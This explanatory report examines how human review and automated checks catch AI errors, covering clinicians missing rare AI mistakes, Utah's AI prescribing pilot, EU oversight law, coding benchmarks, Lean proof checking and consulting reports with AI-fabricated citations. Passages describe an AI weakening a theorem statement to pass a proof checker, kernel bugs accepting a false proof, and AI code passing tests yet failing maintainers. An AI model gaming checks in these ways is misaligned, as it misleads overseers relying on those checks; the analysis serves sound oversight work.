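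### Why reviewers miss rare errors

In most of these experiments, the AI was wrong far more often than a good product would be. Real reviewers may do worse when errors are rare. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005) asked people to search images for a particular kind of object. People missed 7% of the objects when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. People who rarely find anything tend to stop searching sooner, and they need stronger evidence before they say something is there.

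Trust in a machine can also lead reviewers to miss errors. AHRQ, the US government's agency for research on healthcare quality, warns that if AI models rarely make errors, clinicians may become less vigilant and miss the few that occur.

Suppose the error rate of a hospital's AI system falls from 10% to 1% and its reviewer's catch rate falls from 60% to 30%. In 1,000 cases, the number of errors that get through falls from 40 to seven. Patients are still much safer with the better system. But the reviewer now catches three errors instead of 60, so a hospital that relies on review to make an unsafe system safe will get less protection from it than earlier tests suggested.

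Skill may fade too. Bauer (2026), in *The Institutional Window*, models how much work people must keep doing themselves to stay able to catch the AI's failures. If *h* is the share of cases a person works through, their skill stays constant when:

*h* = *γ* ÷ (*φπ* + *γ*)

Here *π* is the AI's failure rate, *φ* reflects how much a person learns from a failure, and *γ* reflects how fast unused skill fades. As failures become rarer, *h* rises. With Bauer's figures, radiologists would have to work through 92% of cases if the AI fails in 10% of them, which would remove most of the reason to use the AI. In the model, people learn only from the AI's failures. That seems too pessimistic, since a radiologist can also learn from an ordinary case when a biopsy result comes back.

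There is some direct evidence that skills fade after people start using AI. Bauer cites a study of experienced doctors who, when working without AI, found precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies before they began using it and in 22.4% afterwards. Other researchers have disputed that AI caused the fall, and the paper carries a correction.

### Who judges first

A hospital can ask the doctor to judge a case before seeing the AI's answer, show the answer first, or give the doctor a finished document to sign. Judging first leaves a record of what the doctor thought, so anyone can later see whether the AI's answer changed the doctor's mind and whether the change was an improvement.

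Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, studied 19 veterinary radiologists, comparing those who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the AI's with those who saw the AI's answer from the start. Those who answered first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong, and less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it. Recording an answer first didn't make the work take longer, contrary to a common objection.

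Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021) found a clearer benefit in a test where 199 members of the public made decisions about food. Some had to decide before seeing the AI's suggestion, while others had to wait for it or ask for it. These groups followed wrong suggestions less often than people who were shown a suggestion with an explanation. They also liked these designs less, so a busy clinic might well switch them off.

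Reviewers who judge a case before seeing the AI's answer don't always re-examine it actively afterward. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists rated mammograms and then reassessed them with AI. When they changed a rating, they sometimes said the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked and sometimes that they trusted it more than themselves. When they changed only their confidence, they mainly cited trust in the AI. If a second opinion from AI mostly makes doctors surer of their answer, they may be less willing to reconsider it later.

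Signing a finished document probably gives the least protection, though no experiment described here compares all three arrangements on the same task. The doctors who edited draft messages had nothing of their own to compare with the draft. LoDuca was in a similar position in *Mata* when he read a colleague's filing for flow and grammar.

Judging before seeing the AI's output suits some tasks better than others. A radiologist can rate a mammogram in about a minute, and the AI's rating is then an independent second reading. A doctor who had to write a clinical note before seeing the AI's version would have no use for the AI. It would be quicker for the doctor to list three or four facts that the note must contain, such as a new drug and its dose, and then check the AI's note for them.

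### What improves detection

Warnings have done little to help reviewers notice AI errors. *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* describes a pilot study that tried to change radiologists' attitudes to AI before they read mammograms and found no significant difference between the groups. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* mentions a chest X-ray experiment in which clinicians followed wrong advice even after they were told the system was unreliable. Explanations of the AI's reasoning don't reliably help either, and *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that they can increase trust in wrong answers. An explanation gives reviewers more reasons to accept an answer, but it usually comes from the same system that made the mistake.

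Experience helps reviewers notice AI errors, at least when they review images. A hospital can't quickly give its radiologists more experience, but it can assign its most experienced ones to the cases where a wrong AI suggestion would do the most harm, instead of leaving trainees to check AI output.

Another option is to plant errors for reviewers to find. Airport security systems insert pictures of weapons into X-rays of real bags and tell screeners afterwards whether they spotted the weapons. This makes targets less rare and measures the catch rate. A hospital could similarly put a few faulty drafts into a doctor's queue, provided the software stops them from reaching a patient. The doctor would lose a little time on each draft but would have a reason to expect an error on any given day.

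### Lawyers and programmers

Many legal rules require people to review AI-generated work, but there are almost no measurements of how well that review works. New York's court system, for example, adopted a model rule in March 2026 that requires people who use AI to "carefully review" their filings. Williams, who works for a New York appeals court, argues that nobody knows how often such review succeeds, because researchers have measured how often legal AI tools fail but not how often lawyers notice.

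Some legal organisations have been advised to track the share of AI output that reviewers accept at first sight. As Williams points out, a high share may mean that the tool is reliable or that the reviewer is lenient. Planting errors in the output would distinguish the two. Lawyers might do better than doctors on false citations, which they can look up, but an omitted precedent would be much harder to catch. A lawyer who knows the field may remember the missing case, but one working in an unfamiliar area would have to search for it. Williams therefore slightly overstates the difficulty in arguing that the only way to find an omitted precedent is to redo the research.

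In a more direct test, Nat McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to criticise code and compared it with contractors paid to review code (*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, 2024). The model caught more bugs than the contractors but also reported bugs that did not exist. Contractors who worked with the model caught about as many bugs as the model alone, with fewer false reports. In this test, the contractors helped more by rejecting false reports than by finding bugs, and false reports are easier to reject when a reviewer can run the program.

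### Utah's prescribing pilot

In October 2026 Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from the company Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments to new patients without a doctor's visit. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026) reports that the system can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. From then until the 500th patient, a doctor reviews the system's decisions after they are made. Beyond that point, a doctor checks a weekly sample.

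The table shows a doctor's chance of noticing at least one faulty prescription, assuming one prescription per patient. It compares a doctor who catches every error with one who catches a third of them, as the doctors editing draft messages did.

| Faulty prescriptions | First 100 patients, perfect reviewer | First 100, one-third caught | First 500 patients, perfect reviewer | First 500, one-third caught |
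|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 99% | 81% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |
| 1 in 100 | 63% | 28% | 99% | 81% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 3% | 39% | 15% |

The scheme would therefore expose a bad system quickly, but it can't show that a good one is very safe. If a perfect reviewer found no errors among 500 patients, the true error rate could still be about 1 in 170. If a reviewer who catches only a third of errors found none, the rate could be about 1 in 56.

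Weekly samples work best for catching sudden changes. Suppose, for illustration, that a doctor checks 20 prescriptions a week and recognizes every faulty one among them. If a software update makes 10% of prescriptions faulty, the doctor has an 88% chance of noticing in the first week. If the rate is 1 in 1,000, the doctor would see a faulty prescription about once a year.

The doctor can also only review what the system recorded. If the AI never asked whether a patient was pregnant, which matters for some acne treatments, the record might look normal. Utah could learn more by having doctors choose a treatment for some patients before they see the AI's choice, and by following up some patients a few weeks later. The pilot is a sensible place to start because a skin cream can do much less harm than a heart drug. For the same reason, a good result would be little evidence of whether 500 patients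 are enough when the drugs are more dangerous.

### Green's critique and Article 14

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) examined 41 policies that rely on people to oversee government algorithms. He argued that people mostly can't do what these policies expect of them, such as judging when an algorithm is wrong and overruling it only then. He also argued that the policies do harm because the promise of human oversight makes flawed algorithms seem acceptable and shifts blame for their errors to the people overseeing them. He proposed that an agency should have to justify using an algorithm, show evidence that the planned oversight works, and get public approval before adopting it.

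Some researchers accept the evidence but want to improve oversight rather than give up on it. Johann Laux (2023), for example, proposed designing institutions on the assumption that overseers will sometimes fail, with collective decisions and limited terms. Gaube and colleagues take a similar approach, since a designer could improve each of their conditions for effective oversight.

Green's general claim is stronger than the medical evidence supports. Human review removed most of the serious errors from speech-recognition notes, and in the Swedish screening trial, radiologists working with AI found more cancers than two radiologists did. But his demand for evidence beforehand fits the experiments well. Doctors who missed two-thirds of faulty drafts considered the drafts safe, so asking reviewers whether they feel able to catch errors is a poor substitute for testing them.

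Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop the system. A separate article requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. The requirements were originally due to apply to most high-risk uses from August 2026, but that year EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as sorting job applications, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

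Article 14 of the EU AI Act sets no minimum catch rate. It requires that overseers be enabled to stay aware of automation bias, but awareness is the remedy with the least support in the experiments. A company could show more convincingly that it meets the oversight requirement by planting errors and publishing how many its overseers caught. The article is stricter about systems that identify people from a distance, such as by their faces. In most cases, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. This resembles double reading, but both people see the system's suggested match, so they may well make the same mistake.

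## Checks run by machine: software tests and formal proofs

A program applies the same check to the last line of a document as to the first, whereas a tired reviewer may not. Software and mathematics both rely on such checks, and neither field generally licenses its practitioners or fines them for mistakes, though a programmer who ships a bug may lose a job and a mathematician who publishes a false theorem may lose some reputation. These fields therefore help show whether reliable checking needs the opposing parties and sanctions that courts use.

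### What each check establishes

Suppose an AI assistant writes a small program that takes the date of an accident and calculates the last day to sue, which is two years later. The first check is the compiler, which translates the code into instructions a computer can run. It rejects code that breaks the rules of the programming language and, in many languages, code that mixes incompatible kinds of data, for example by adding two years to a person's name. But a program that mistakenly adds three years instead of two can still compile.

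A test suite, which is a set of sample inputs with the answers the program should give, would probably catch that mistake. Many projects run one automatically after every change. One test might check that the program returns 10 May 2025 for an accident on 10 May 2023. But 20 such tests cover only 20 of the more than 36,000 dates in a century. The program might crash when given an accident on 29 February 2024, because 2026 has no such day, and the tests would miss this unless somebody had thought of leap years. If the AI assistant wrote the tests as well as the program, both may contain the same misunderstanding.

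In code review, another programmer reads the change before it becomes part of the main version of the software. Review needs human attention, and reviewers miss things, but they can also question what the program is supposed to do.

A proof checker can establish that the program gives the right answer for every possible date. Someone first has to define "right" in a formal language, for example as the same day and month two years later, or 28 February if that date doesn't exist. The checker then verifies every step of a proof that the program always meets this definition.

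The definition still leaves out the rule that when a deadline falls on a Sunday, American federal courts generally accept the filing on Monday. For an accident on 2 March 2023, the program would give Sunday 2 March 2025 as the last day, so a lawyer who trusted it might turn away a client who came in on Monday and still had time to sue. This could happen even though the proof contains no mistake, because compilers, tests and proof checkers all compare work with a specification (a statement of what the work should do) and can't detect errors or omissions in the specification itself.

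### Code that passes its tests

Maintainers, who decide which changes enter a software project, often want more than passing tests. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. In those experiments, models that scored well on test-based benchmarks often wrote changes that maintainers would not have accepted.

Lu and colleagues work at Cognition, which sells an AI programming agent called Devin. For their benchmark, FrontierCode, more than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks based on projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. The developers also listed the faults that would make them reject a change. A solution with any of these faults scores zero, and the rest get a score for quality.

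Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, has larger tasks and stricter criteria. The best model at launch, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 45.5%. Acceptable changes can also lose points, so this score doesn't mean that maintainers would refuse 54.5% of the model's changes. Some of the solutions don't work at all, so the score also doesn't show how much code passes its tests and is then refused.

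Users leave many of the requirements unstated. For instance, a user may report a bug in one part of a program when the same bug exists in a parallel part. A test based on the report would pass once the AI fixed the first part, but a maintainer would expect the AI to fix both. Other objections concern maintenance more than correctness, for example that the AI wrote new code for something the project can already do.

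Tests can also reject correct code. SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks that OpenAI released in August 2024, became a standard measure of AI coding ability. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (February 2026) explained that some of the tests were too narrow or too wide. A narrow test accepts only one way of writing the solution. If it expects the error message "No such date", it will reject a program that prints "This date does not exist". A wide test checks for something that isn't in the task description.

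These faults are easy to overlook because the original programmer's code passed the benchmark's tests, which came from the projects' own fixes. In an ordinary project, a programmer who sees a faulty test fail can correct it, but a model taking the benchmark has no access to the tests, so it gets a lower score. OpenAI also found that some of the material was in models' training data, which raises their scores without improving their programming.

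### How much code review catches

No one seems to have published figures for the share of AI-introduced defects that human reviewers catch in everyday code review. An older experiment gives a rough idea of how well people find security flaws. Anne Edmundson and colleagues (2013) hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known flaws. On average, each developer found about a third of the flaws, and none found all seven.

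The FrontierCode benchmark offers some indirect evidence about what code review misses. Cognition started with changes that software projects had already accepted, then had people and AI tools check them again. They often found unusual cases that the accepted code handled badly, and an AI agent found a security hole in one project's code. In 80% of the tasks, the benchmark's reference solution now differs from the version the project accepted. Some of those differences may have nothing to do with errors, so the figure isn't a failure rate for code review.

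Measuring a test suite is much easier. In mutation testing, software makes many small changes to working code, such as replacing "less than" with "less than or equal to", and reruns the tests after each one. If the tests fail for 150 of 200 changes, they have caught 75%. Some changes don't affect what the program does, so the tests may be slightly better than that figure suggests. Planting bugs could also test a project's reviewers, but it would use up volunteers' time.

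### How Lean checks a proof

In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a partly computer-based proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack balls. After about four years, the journal's referees were 99% certain that the proof was right but couldn't verify all of it. Hales then led a project to write the whole proof in a formal language that a computer could check. This took about 20 years of human work, according to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026). In 2026 an AI system from Anthropic took 11 days to produce a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

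That proof is in Lean, the proof checker most popular with mathematicians. Its users can cite nearly 300,000 theorems from a shared library called mathlib instead of proving them again. A small part of Lean called the kernel checks that each step follows from the definitions, the axioms (assumptions accepted without proof) and earlier results. Lecture notes from MIT call everything outside the kernel, including AI-written code, "untrusted search".

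The author's care and honesty therefore matter much less than in a court filing. An AI system can try a thousand faulty proofs without doing harm, because the kernel rejects them all, so threatening the author with a fine would add almost no protection.

Programmers can use the same method on software that people rely on every day. A presentation from Lean (2026) quotes Son Ho, who works on Microsoft's cryptography library SymCrypt: "We are verifying code faster than we can write it."

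### A correct proof of the wrong statement

Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is 3 or more. Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a two-line version that leaves out the word "positive". Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so this version is false. Lean accepts it as a well-formed statement but would reject any proof of it.

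Suppose someone repairs the statement by adding the condition *a* > 0 but types *a* < 0 by mistake. No natural number is less than zero, so the theorem no longer covers any cases. That alone makes it true, and Lean would accept a very short proof. The file could still be titled "Fermat's Last Theorem". In a discussion among Lean users, Rute (2025) warned that contradictory conditions can make an empty proof look believable, though this had been rare until then.

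Anyone who knows Lean could spot the wrong sign in a two-line statement, but some statements depend on thousands of lines of definitions. Xena describes a Lean version of the Hodge conjecture, an open problem in geometry, that needs more than 10,000 lines of definitions beyond those in mathlib. The company Axiom used AI to produce a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of symmetry. The statement of that theorem depends on about 5,600 lines of crucial definitions, and Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the definitions of the exceptional groups.

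Xena considers Axiom's proof the best evidence that the statement is right. That is reasonable, because a careless mistake in a definition would probably make such a detailed theorem false and therefore impossible to prove. But some mistakes make a theorem easier to prove, as the Fermat example shows.

Comparator, a program listed on Lean's package site Reservoir, keeps a theorem's statement in a separate file from its proof. It checks that the proof establishes that exact statement using only axioms on an approved list. This stops an AI system from weakening the theorem or adding a convenient assumption. A person still has to read the statement carefully.

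### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts that an unreleased model had written on 372 mathematical problems, and it withdrew three of them the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated both an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 others, in some cases to repair a proof or correct a statement, according to 金融界's *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026).

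It isn't clear whether OpenAI or an outside reader noticed the sign error. A spokesperson said the company welcomed scrutiny from mathematicians and would withdraw any paper it couldn't fix.

About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, but the three withdrawn ones did not, according to Xena. Lean is good at catching a wrong sign, because the steps that depend on it no longer follow. But the withdrawals are weak evidence that the manuscripts with Lean code are more reliable. All three came from one error, and since more than half of the manuscripts had no Lean code, the error could easily have fallen among them by chance.

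A paper with Lean code may still have an unchecked main theorem. Xena counts 290 theorems with code, and for about 38 of them the code doesn't state the paper's main result. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had not claimed that the code covered more, but a reader who saw "Lean code included" could easily assume it did.

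By these figures, more than 400 of the 722 papers had no machine-checked proof of their main result, so mathematicians would have to read them. A group formed to protect mathematics from AI objected that mathematicians had not asked for this work and urged them to stop working with OpenAI.

### When the paper and the Lean proof differ

A paper can contain a wrong argument even if Lean has verified its main theorem. *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) gives a small example. The theorem states that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The paper's deliberately faulty proof factors the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which equals −1 at *x* = 0, while the original expression equals 1.

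They asked ChatGPT to put this argument into Lean. ChatGPT used the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), and Lean accepted the proof. The theorem is true and the Lean proof is valid, but the written proof is still wrong.

They found similar mismatches in OpenAI's proof that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can "blow up", producing infinite speeds. One lemma in the paper controls a function's first *m* derivatives (rates of change) using *m* + 4 derivatives of another function. The closest result in the Lean code needs *m* + 5, so it is weaker than the published lemma. GPT-6 Astra found the difference in under four minutes when the researchers asked it to compare the two versions.

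Bastounis and colleagues conclude that the paper's proof needs the same peer review as any other, though they do not claim it is wrong. Their conclusion holds for anyone who wants to understand the argument or reuse the lemma. Someone who only needs to know that the equations can blow up can rely on the Lean proof, provided its final statement is correct.

They also prove that no algorithm can translate every mathematical text faithfully into a formal language. The proof covers all possible texts, including extremely ambiguous ones, so it doesn't rule out people or AI systems comparing a particular paper with its Lean code.

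### Bugs in the proof checker

The kernel can contain bugs too. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known open problem about whole numbers. Lean accepted it because it exploited a bug that let the kernel accept a false statement. Lean's developers pushed a fix one hour after receiving a report of the bug, according to *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* by Lean's creator, de Moura (2026).

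Users can guard against such bugs by running a proof through a second checker. But an older version of nanoda, Lean's main independent checker, also accepted the false proof, because of a different bug that its developers had just fixed. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the kernel because its programmers copied that part of the kernel's design. Extra checkers help most when different people write them in different ways.

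Lean now comes with four additional checkers. De Moura (2026) reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that one of them, con-leche, has a formal proof that its method can't accept a contradiction. An AI system wrote both the checker and this proof under close human supervision. The proof doesn't rule out bugs in the software that runs con-leche, so the developers also made a version in another programming language.

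Breitner, who created con-leche, recounts in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that mathematicians used it in November to check an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Breitner had not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked to.

A proof can also be too large for a reader's computer to check. Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines of code, and when Xena's author tried to check it, their computer ran out of memory. The author made no claim about the proof until Anthropic provided access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Readers without access to such a machine have to trust someone else's report that the proof passed.

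### What a machine could check in other fields

Law, medicine and science all involve some questions whose answers a program can calculate. In *Fivehouse*, a program given the decision's page range could have caught the citation to a page past the end of the decision. A program could also have calculated that Mata sued more than two years after his flight, but it could not have settled whether the airline's bankruptcy had paused the two-year limit, which was the point in dispute.

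Prescribing software can compare a dose with the patient's weight and flag a drug to which the patient is allergic. It can also catch missing information, but only if someone thought to require it. In Utah's acne pilot, for example, software could refuse to issue certain treatments until someone had recorded whether the patient was pregnant.

In science, simple arithmetic can expose an impossible result. Suppose a paper reports that 28 people gave whole-number ratings with an average of 5.19. Ratings that total 145 average 5.18, and ratings that total 146 average 5.21, so no set of ratings can produce 5.19. Software can also recalculate statistical results from the numbers in a paper. When Michèle Nuijten and colleagues (2016) ran such a program on psychology papers from 1985 to 2013, half of the papers it could check contained at least one inconsistency, and about one in eight contained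 one that might have changed a conclusion.

An automatic check can show that a reported average is possible even if the data were invented, or that a dose suits a patient's weight even if the treatment is wrong. Automatic checks could give reviewers more time to look for these errors. But if a hospital's software contains an outdated dose limit, it will apply that limit to every patient until someone questions it.

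## Reports that no one is assigned to check

A consultant's report can influence how a government hires nurses or cuts off welfare payments, yet often nobody outside the firm has the job of checking it. No opponent gains by attacking it, nobody risks professional discipline by signing it, and no editor or judge decides whether to accept it. The same is true of many reports by government commissions and development banks, and of some supplements that newspapers buy from outside suppliers. The buyer can refuse the work, but buyers often pay for reports because they lack the time or expertise to do the research themselves.

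### Five cases from 2025

| Work | Released or dated | Time until someone reported the errors | Who noticed | AI use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte's welfare review for Australia | 4 July | 7 weeks | A university researcher | Admitted |
| Deloitte's health staffing plan for Newfoundland and Labrador | 29 May | 25 weeks | Journalists | Admitted for some citations |
| The White House's "Make America Healthy Again" report | 22 May | 1 week | Journalists | Inferred |
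| A World Bank report on obesity | March | 9 months | A university researcher | Inferred |
| A newspaper's summer reading list | 18 May | 2 days | An author on social media | Admitted |

In December 2024 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the accounting and consulting firm Deloitte to review the system that penalises jobseekers who miss appointments or other obligations. Fortune (2025) reports that Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at Sydney University, alerted the media to errors in Deloitte's report, including an invented quotation from a court judgment. A journalist's email to the department, published in its *Documents released under FOI*, lists other errors. Deloitte had cited two books by the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, who confirmed that neither exists. It had also cited a real article about welfare conditions under the wrong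 title, and used it to support principles of software design.

Deloitte apologised to the employment department and blamed badly transcribed citations. On 2 September it told the Department of Finance that it had used generative AI to summarise a legal case and complete citations, and that this had probably contributed to the errors. The employment department had agreed only to the use of AI to analyse computer code. In its letter about the corrected version, Deloitte mentioned a new disclosure about the code analysis but none about the citations.

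Deloitte refunded the final instalment of A$97,587, about 22% of a contract that CFO Dive reports was originally worth roughly A$440,000. In Deloitte's *Apology* (2025), the firm's Australian chief executive wrote that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". So the firm had an internal check, but its staff skipped it and the client didn't notice.

The Newfoundland plan runs to 526 pages and cost the province nearly C$1.6 million. The Independent's *Major N.L. healthcare report contains errors likely generated by A.I* identified at least four references that don't exist or appear not to. One was cited for the claim that recruiting locally is usually the cheapest way to find staff. The Independent's *Deloitte breaks silence on N.L. healthcare report* quotes Deloitte as saying it used AI "selectively" for a small number of citations, and reports that the firm denied using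 it to write the plan. The firm promised corrections and stood by its recommendations, but did not answer questions about a refund.

The "Make America Healthy Again" report on children's health cited more than 500 sources, seven of which didn't exist, according to NOTUS's *The MAHA Report Cites Studies That Don’t Exist*. It also misdescribed real ones. It cited a review of antidepressants that had not looked at therapy as evidence that therapy works at least as well as drugs, and it presented a study of college students as one of children. The White House blamed "formatting issues" and declined to comment on AI. Kennard and Manto (2025) report in *‘Make America Healthy Again’ Report Cites Nonexistent Studies* that the White House replaced all seven references on the day the NOTUS story appeared, five of them with completely different ones.

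Muhammad Azam, a researcher in Lahore, came across a World Bank report in a WhatsApp group about sports science and recognised some suspect publications in its reference list. Retraction Watch then checked 148 academic references and found that 14 were to papers that don't exist (*World Bank report ‘removed for review’ of nonexistent references*, 2025). The Bank withdrew the report but did not answer a question about how it reviews reports. The report's authors did not explain how the nonexistent references got there.

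A summer reading list in a supplement to the *Chicago Sun-Times* and *The Philadelphia Inquirer* included 10 fake books out of 15, according to Gizmodo's *Chicago Paper Publishes ‘Summer Reading List’ of Fake Books Created With AI*. The writer admitted using AI and not checking its output, according to Fortune (2025). King Features, which had sold the supplement to the papers, fired him. *Chicago Sun-Times Prints AI-Generated Summer Reading List With Books That Don't Exist* (Willison, 2025) quotes an interview in which the *Sun-Times*' owner said that nobody there had reviewed the supplement, mainly because it came from a newspaper publisher. Newspapers normally have editors to check their articles, but here each company could assume that another had done it.

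### How outsiders found the errors

Chatbots often attach an invented title to the name of a real researcher, who can then deny writing the paper. Crawford did so in the Australian case. Katherine Keyes, an epidemiologist, told NOTUS that the study of teenage anxiety under her name was not a real paper. Martha MacLeod, a retired nursing professor, told The Independent that her team had never had the financial data for the cost study that Deloitte credited to it. A reference with invented authors has nobody to deny it, so these cases may overrepresent fakes with real names.

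The number of readers also seems to matter. People spotted the fake books within two days and the White House's fake studies within a week, while visitors had downloaded the World Bank report only 133 times before it came down. Five cases are too few to establish a pattern, but this one is plausible because nobody is required to look for errors. If a confidential report has only six readers, its errors may go unnoticed until one of them decides to check.

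Deloitte and the US health department both said that correcting the citations left their conclusions unchanged. That may be true, since a writer can reach a sound conclusion and then ask a chatbot for references. But if replacing a source with a completely different one changes nothing, the claim wasn't based on the original source, and readers still need to know what it was based on.

### Further cases in 2026

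GPTZero, the AI-detection company, has looked for these errors more systematically. In May 2026, EY Canada withdrew a cybersecurity report after GPTZero found that more than 70% of the report's 27 citations were fabricated, broken or wrong, according to National Technology News' *EY withdraws AI-generated cybersecurity report after fabricated citations found*. EY told reporters that it had not produced the report for a client, according to Computing's *EY cybersecurity report pulled after probe finds 'AI hallucinations'*.

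KPMG withdrew a report on AI the following month. City AM's *KPMG report on AI found riddled with AI hallucinations* says that only five of the report's 45 citations point accurately to real sources and describes the titles of the other 40 as fake. But 28 of those 40 garble a real source, according to a GPTZero finding quoted in EMARKETER's *AI hallucinations spark a trust crisis for consulting firms*, so at most 12 are wholly invented. The railway company, bank and other organisations that KPMG had described as using AI also disputed what it said about them.

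GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations* found only four fake citations in four reports by PwC's Middle East firm. The larger problem was claims that did not appear in the real sources cited for them. One report said China had 13 million public charging points for electric vehicles, but its source gives 3.58 million. GPTZero suspects the larger number came from a figure for electric car sales. Another report said four governments were using a PwC product called Citizen Pulse, but none of the cited pages supported this. GPTZero inferred AI use from the text, and one link also carried a tag showing it came from ChatGPT. The *Financial Times* verified the findings, according to International Accounting Bulletin.

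*Accenture accused of publishing major research full of AI hallucinations* (Cawley, 2026) reports similar allegations against another consulting firm in November, involving up to 15 fictitious citations and case studies.

A lawsuit sometimes gives a government document an opponent. In June 2026 the US health department announced new conditions for grants to prevent teenage pregnancy. Local governments and non-profit groups sued, and on 19 August Judge Christopher Cooper of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia blocked the policy while the case continued. He found in *Hennepin County, Minnesota v. United States Department of Health and Human Services* (2026) that the policy was likely to be unlawful, mainly because Congress had not intended such conditions and the department had not justified them.

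In a passage Public Citizen quotes, Cooper also noted that some of the cited studies "appear either not to exist or not to support the propositions". Of seven cited articles, two appeared to be invented and three were not in the journals named, according to Techdirt's *Court Tells HHS To Stop Using AI To Cite Fake Studies*.

The plaintiffs could challenge the grant conditions because the conditions affected their funding. But the "Make America Healthy Again" report imposed no duties on anyone, and American courts generally review only agency decisions that have legal effects. A faulty report can therefore shape a policy before anyone can challenge it in court.

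### An audit and a consulting report from the same firm

Chris Bruce, a resident of Newfoundland, complained to the province's accounting regulator about Deloitte's health plan. In May 2026 the regulator's complaints committee replied that it had no power to investigate. Brake (2026) explains in *Deloitte used AI in $1.6M government report* that the province had hired Deloitte Inc., a consulting company that the regulator does not register. The regulator registers Deloitte LLP, the accounting firm, but that firm had no part in the plan.

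| | Financial audit opinion | Consulting report |
|---|---|---|
| Standards | Published auditing standards | Whatever the contract requires |
| Who answers for it | The firm and a named partner | The firm |
| Outside inspection | A regulator reads a selection of audit files | Usually none |
| Professional discipline | Fines, suspension or loss of licence | Usually none |
| Who can sue | The client and sometimes investors | Usually only the client |

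Accounting bodies do discipline auditors. CPA Ontario's *Settlement Agreement* records formal allegations against Deloitte LLP under Canadian auditing standards. In a separate agreement with one of the firm's audit partners, CPA Ontario describes how auditors changed their computer clocks to backdate their sign-offs on audit documents. It identified at least 35 of its members at Deloitte who had taken part. Deloitte had reported the problem itself. The case shows that people can treat an audit signature as a formality, as Peter LoDuca did with his court filing in *Mata*.

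Haber argues that professional liability rules are poorly suited to AI errors because they presume intentional misconduct. That seems overstated, since a negligence claim doesn't require intent. For consulting reports, the bigger obstacle is usually who can bring a claim. A jobseeker who loses benefits because of a faulty report has no contract with the firm that wrote it.

### How audit inspection works

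In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the auditors of listed companies. Every year it inspects the firms with more than 100 such clients, and it inspects smaller firms at least every three years. Its inspectors choose most audits because they look risky and some at random. They read the parts of the file where mistakes are most likely, such as the tests of a company's revenue, and question the audit team. The firm can respond in writing before the PCAOB publishes its findings, which leave out the client's name.

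The PCAOB's most serious inspection finding is that a firm gave an audit opinion without enough evidence. In its 2024 inspections, it found this in 39% of the audits it reviewed across all firms, down from 46% a year earlier. For the American Big Four firms, the rate fell from 26% to 20%. An auditor can skip a necessary test and still reach the right answer, so these figures do not show how many companies had false accounts. The inspectors also deliberately look for difficult audits, so the rates do not represent audits in general.

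The PCAOB chooses audit files to inspect without waiting for a complaint, but nobody does that for consulting reports. A handful of consulting scandals could look better than a 20% failure rate in audit inspections simply because no inspector has read the consulting firms' files.

Regulators know much less about how auditors use AI. PCAOB staff reported in 2024 that the firms they spoke to were using generative AI mainly for administration and research, such as drafting memos and searching internal guidance. In 2025 Britain's Financial Reporting Council found that the six largest audit firms generally didn't measure how their automated tools, including AI, affected audit quality. Neither review counted AI errors in finished audits, so inspections haven't yet shown how well auditors catch them.

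### Private checks by clients

The public cases leave out every error that a client caught before release, so we can't conclude from them that consulting catches fewer AI errors than law does.

A client that finds an invented reference in a draft will probably tell only the firm and ask it to fix the error. The number of public scandals therefore doesn't show what share of faulty reports get caught. Suppose 1,000 draft reports contain invented references and outsiders expose 10 of them. Clients and outsiders together caught 91% of the faulty reports if clients got another 900 fixed, but only 1% if clients got none fixed.

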